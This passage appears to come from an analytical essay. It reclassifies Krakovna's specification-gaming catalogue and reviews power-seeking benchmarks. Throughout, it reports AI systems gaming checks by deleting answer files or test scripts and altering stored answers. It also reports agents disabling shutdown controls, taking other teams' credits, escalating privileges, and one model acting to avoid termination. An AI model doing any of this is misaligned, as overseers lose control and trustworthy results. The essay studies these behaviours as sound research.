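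The nine entries that pass the strictest grade on every reading are the football throw-in, the suffocating creatures, the cannibals and the six clear cases of control. The gripper and Eurisko's fleet both helped with later results, but it is debatable whether anyone had ruled them out. The count includes the gripper, because the researchers disabled it on purpose and expected the arm only to push, but leaves out the fleet, because Lenat was happy to use loopholes.

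Two clear gains don't meet the second grade. The extra key in Montezuma's Revenge may not have earned the agent any points. In the space game Elite Dangerous, computer-controlled ships got weapons that were far too powerful, apparently because a networking fault let them combine the properties of different weapons. Weapons are a resource, but the entry doesn't mention a score or any learning by the ships.

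Among the disputed cases, the treasure room, the endless Q\*bert level and the wall-climbing robots fit the definitions, though the gains were small. The Avida organisms fit if we count gains to a line of descent rather than to a single organism. The Sonic agent earned reward as it moved through the wall, so its new position may have had no further value to it. H59's false credit may have brought it more running time, but Lenat does not report that it did.

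CycleGAN is a pair of networks meant to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. Training rewarded them for recovering the original photograph, although a street map leaves out most of its detail. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe how the first network hid the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see. The dots on one white roof were recovered perfectly, even though the map showed plain grey there. The hidden data counts as a resource because the second network needed it at a later step. The evolved radio circuit's signal does not count, because the circuit had no later step at which to use it.

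In the wall sensor entry, a simulated agent was supposed to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor. Instead, it found a way to press an object against the sensor so that the sensor stayed active after contact ended. The entry omits what the sensor did. Presumably the agent needed the stack to keep the sensor on while it did something else, which would make this a gain in control. But if the designers rewarded an active sensor directly, the agent gained only a false score.

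### The entries that gained only a score

The remaining 41 entries fall into six rough groups.

- Eight are loops or badly aimed rewards: the boat, the bicycle, the soccer robot, the Elevator Action agent, the Q\*bert agent that lured Coily off the pyramid, a pinball agent that nudged the table so that the ball kept crossing a high-scoring switch, a line-following robot that reversed along a straight stretch to avoid a curve, and a robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards because it had no bumpers there.
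- Eight exploit faulty physics or arithmetic: the aircraft controller, the carbon atoms, the creatures that twitched, clapped, sank into the floor or hooked their legs together, a creature that snapped out of bounds when it should have clung to the ceiling, and a simulated cheetah whose speed overflowed.
- Eight are odd bodies or movements: the falling and pole-vaulting creatures, the Lego arm, an arm that moved the table instead of the block on it, a walker that grew very long legs and fell onto the goal, a robot that wedged the ball it was carrying into a leg joint, a pancake robot that threw its pancake as high as it could, and a model of the human body that hopped and dived instead of running.
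- Eight involve a reward or judge that was wrong: the robot hand, the empty list, four Atari agents that fooled a learned model of the reward, an arm that fooled an image classifier, and a text generator that wrote obscenities after a bug reversed its reward.
- Five depend on stray signals or imperfect models: the radio, the disconnected logic cells, networks that learned the order of edible and poisonous mushrooms instead of their appearance, a classifier that inferred an image's label from its location on the hard drive, and planners that exploited errors in their own predictions.
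- Four stop, pass or die: the Tetris pause, a Go program that passed forever, the Road Runner agent, and Playfun's deliberate deaths in Bubble Bobble.

Changing the rule would affect the total more than settling most of the individual disputes. If a momentary burst of energy counted as a resource, the list would include the twitching, clapping and floor-bouncing creatures. If staying in play counted as gaining an option, it would include the boat and the Tetris pause. If every leaked clue counted as a resource, it would include the mushroom networks and the image classifier. With all seven of these and all the disputed cases, 28 of the 62 entries would involve a gain.

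### What goes with a gain

The table compares the nine clear cases by how the behaviour arose, how long a run lasted, what remained after the action, and whether the system had rivals. A rival here is another player or organism that can win or lose against the system, so the monsters in Doom do not count.

| Case | Selected by | Length of run | What lasted | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football throw-in | Reinforcement learning | One drill | The empty goal, briefly | Yes |
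| Ramps pushed out | Reinforcement learning | 240 steps | The ramps' absence | Yes |
| Distant tic-tac-toe move | Evolution | One game | The rival's crash | Yes |
| Crashed strategy games | Evolution | One match | The program's place in the population | Yes |
| Vanishing hockey player | Search ahead | One game | The player's absence | Yes |
| Deleted answer files | Evolution | One test run | The files' absence | No |
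| Doom monsters | Evolution | Over 2,000 steps | Nothing, so the controller had to keep suppressing fireballs | No |
| Suffocating creatures | Evolution | No episodes | Stored energy | Yes |
| Cannibals | Evolution | No episodes | Stored energy | Yes |

Gains are most strongly associated with the presence of rivals. Thirteen of the 62 entries have rivals: ten games or contests and three populations of competing organisms. Eight of these 13 pass the strictest grade, compared with eight of the other 49. Part of the difference comes from the definition, because control includes deciding what an opponent can do, which is impossible for a system without opponents. But the association also has a practical explanation, because a program in a contest can score by hindering its opponent, which is often easier than playing well.

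Even when a system has a rival, it may gain more reward by giving up control than by keeping it. Dharna and colleagues report that agents in the strategy game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area in which the learned program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently, so the agents won more and their reward rose.

Evolution and reinforcement learning each produced 26 of the entries, but ten of the evolved cases pass the strictest grade, compared with three of the reinforcement learning cases. Look-ahead search or planning produced six entries, of which two pass, and one of the catalog's other four entries passes. This doesn't show that evolution favours power, because many of the evolved systems were programs that could delete files or crash other software, or organisms in a shared world, while the reinforcement learning agents mostly had a joystick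 or a robot arm. Four of the reinforcement learning entries also describe much the same trick against a learned reward model.

A resource is storable by definition, so finding that storage goes with resource gains would be circular. In the catalog, being able to store something wasn't enough to make a system build up a reserve. The player in Q\*bert, Road Runner and Bubble Bobble has spare lives, and all three systems deliberately spent them. The creatures in the two artificial worlds used their stored energy to survive and breed, the only things selection rewarded.

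The list doesn't give the length of each run, so a full comparison is impossible, but all three worlds without episodes (Polyworld, Avida and the suffocation game) produced gains in resources, which can build up over time or across generations. Control does not need much time, since the tic-tac-toe program crashed its rivals with a single move. In most cases of control, the lasting effect was a change to something outside the system, such as a missing file or ramp.

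### Why 16 out of 62 is not a rate

Sixteen of the 62 entries, or 26 per cent, involve a gain in resources, options or control. The list is not a statistical sample, so this share does not estimate how likely a system that games its specification is to make such a gain. The copy also lacks around ten entries from the full list. If all ten involved such a gain, the share would be about 36 per cent, and if none did, about 22 per cent.

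The entries also vary in how much they cover. The hide-and-seek entry combines four exploits, while one 2018 study of learned reward models accounts for three entries and Playfun for another three. Splitting or merging entries would change the percentage without adding evidence.

Krakovna included only clear hacks, so the catalog leaves out many gains in resources, options or control. For example, hiders in the hide-and-seek experiment locked the ramps away, which is the experiment's best example of an instrumental gain. The entry doesn't mention this because the designers allowed it. A list of hacks therefore can't show how often systems gather resources by permitted means.

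Researchers also tend to fix a flaw soon after they notice it, so the record usually ends with the first exploit the system found. According to Dharna and colleagues, the StarCraft agents that left the battlefield had earlier exploited a reward for damaging enemy shields, which grow back. The agents let the enemy recover and then attacked again. They learned to leave the battlefield after the designers closed that loophole. If the designers had stopped after that fix, a catalog would contain only the shield exploit.

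Most of the environments held little worth acquiring. In roughly two-thirds of the 41 entries without a gain, the system was a body, an arm, a circuit or a program with nothing to store and no opponent to control. The lack of a gain in these entries is little evidence of what the same method would do in an environment with more to acquire. But excluding them fairly would be hard, because the gripper and the answer files also looked like unlikely settings for a gain until one occurred.

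Whether a system finds an exploit also depends on its skill. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent playing NetHack, a dungeon game, that was supposed to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. The agent stayed on the first level, killed and ate a yellow mould, and began to hallucinate, which made nearby monsters change their appearance at random. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the game's check recorded a success. The agent was credited with success in 40 per cent of its attempts, using a trick that earlier algorithms had never found. If a weaker agent had shown no such behaviour in the same game, that would have been more a sign of its weakness than of a sound environment.

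Their collection also includes a Minecraft agent that earned reward for crafting items it did not have. It clicked on a recipe and closed the window at the right moment, which made the item appear in the inventory but left it unusable. The agent therefore gained no resource, and it lacked the crafting table it needed to make anything better. In another case, Google DeepMind's program-writing system FunSearch found the correct answer in memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. This gave the system control over how its answers were judged, much like deleting the answer files. The newer cases therefore include some that involve a gain in resources or control and some that don't, but Dharna and colleagues also curated theirs, so they can't be used to estimate how common such gains are.

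### Measuring power in text games

Measuring a rate requires a fixed set of tasks and a record of every run. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark Pan and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure power this way. It has 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the agent reads a passage and picks an action from a list. Labels on the scenes record how each choice affects the agent's power and other characters.

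Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, give the benchmark's definition of power as the ability to influence the state of the world. It has four parts: physical energy, money, effects on well-being, and social influence. For an agent that follows policy π, the score is

Power(π) = (1/k) · Σ (E_watts + E_money + E_wellbeing + E_influence).

Each E is the sum of one kind of label over a whole playthrough, and the formula averages the total over k playthroughs. It does not measure whether the power later helped the agent or whether the designers minded, so it corresponds to the broadest of the three grades, any gain.

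The survey *AI Deception* (2023) summarises Pan and colleagues' finding that agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical restraints achieved the most goals and also behaved unethically most often. Mujtaba and colleagues later ran ten of the games themselves. On a scale where an agent that picks actions at random has a power score of 100, the trained agent scored 164. It also earned 30 per cent of the available points, compared with 12 per cent for random play.

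A second agent earned nearly as many points with much less power, which complicates the apparent evidence that power helps an agent score. This agent had an "artificial conscience", a classifier that lowered the value of harmful or power-seeking actions during training. It earned 28 per cent of the points, and its power was 106. Compared with the first agent, it lost about nine-tenths of the power above the random level but only about a tenth of the extra points. Most of the first agent's additional power was therefore unnecessary for its score, at least in these ten games. The first agent may have gained that power because the same choices happened to bring both points and power.

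LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, scored 101 for power in the same test. It earned only 13 per cent of the points, barely better than chance, so a power score close to the random level is unsurprising and is weak evidence of restraint.

### What a model writes about power

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, tests language models with 76 written tasks covering shutdown evasion, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. A second model judges whether each answer expresses this kind of reasoning, so the benchmark measures what a model writes, not whether it gained anything.

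*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used it to follow one openly available model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training. After the model learned to imitate example answers, the judge flagged 25 per cent of its responses. The rate rose to 38 per cent after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. It peaked at 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 12 per cent by the end.

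The overall fall is reasonably well supported. Thirteen tasks changed from flagged to unflagged between the first and last of these stages, and three changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The peak is much less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers at that stage.

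The test itself may also explain part of the fall. Alparslan and colleagues cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, and reinforcement learning often makes a reasoning model's answers longer. An answer cut off while the model was still working through the question would be less likely to contain anything the judge could flag. The result still counts against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always produces more talk of this kind. Since the training rewarded correct solutions to bounded problems, it may have done little to encourage power-seeking.

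### What agents do when a shortcut helps

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models real tools and seven office-like jobs on a simulated computer. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included taking cloud credits from another team, using an account with a higher quota, and disabling the controls that would shut a machine down. A program checked the state of the computer afterwards, so the result did not depend on how a model described its actions.

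The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Models took it in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked and the shortcut was banned, and in 37 of 210 when the official procedure could not succeed. Telling them that success was critical made no difference.

One comparison comes close to removing the later benefit, a test that most classic cases lack. The rules allowed the shortcut in two of the eight conditions, but it helped with the job in only one of them. The published differences imply that models took it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped and in 1 of 210 when it didn't, which is good evidence that its usefulness drove the behaviour. Those 18 of the 86 cases broke no rule, so they would fail the strictest of the three grades.

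Most of the models behaved more like stuck employees than like systems seeking power. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed a shortcut towards the task in 83 of the 86 cases they reviewed. In 74 of those 83, the model had tried the official route first. In a small follow-up where the procedure was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy and an approved way to report that the job was stuck each cut this to 4 of 18.

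### Taking more than the task requires

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) uses a narrower definition, counting an action as power-seeking only if the system acquires resources, evades oversight or resists termination beyond what its task requires. Under this definition, a model may take administrator rights if it needs them to finish a job, but also giving itself permanent access counts as power-seeking. In the paper's experiment, seven models worked as administrators of a Linux computer and completed ten jobs in each run, for a total of 2,800 jobs.

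A model acting as judge flagged 51 of the jobs, and people confirmed 40 of these, or 1.4 per cent of all the jobs. People also checked a sample of the unflagged jobs and agreed with the judge on every one. To test whether the judge could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues separately ran a model 40 times with instructions to expand its privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged every run.

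Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 5.6 per cent after correction for the judge's errors, while the other six models ranged from 0 to 1.5 per cent. In many of these cases Gemini had seen the next job in the queue and started it without instructions, which Azarm and colleagues attribute partly to hallucination. Threatening termination for poor results did not raise the overall rate, but it made Claude Opus 4.6 go back and repair failed jobs more often, and the model openly said that it wanted to stay above the threshold.

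In the same study, the judge flagged specification gaming in about 3.6 per cent of jobs, averaged over the seven models, twice the 1.8 per cent for power-seeking before correction. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 8.4 per cent for specification gaming and 2 per cent for power-seeking.

The two categories overlap more than these figures show. After struggling for 15 turns to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that tested its work. Azarm and colleagues list this as specification gaming, but deleting a test also gives the model control over how its work is judged. One of GenProg's programs gained the same kind of control by deleting the answer files. By the catalog's three questions, some of the jobs that Azarm and colleagues count only as gaming would therefore also count as gains in control.
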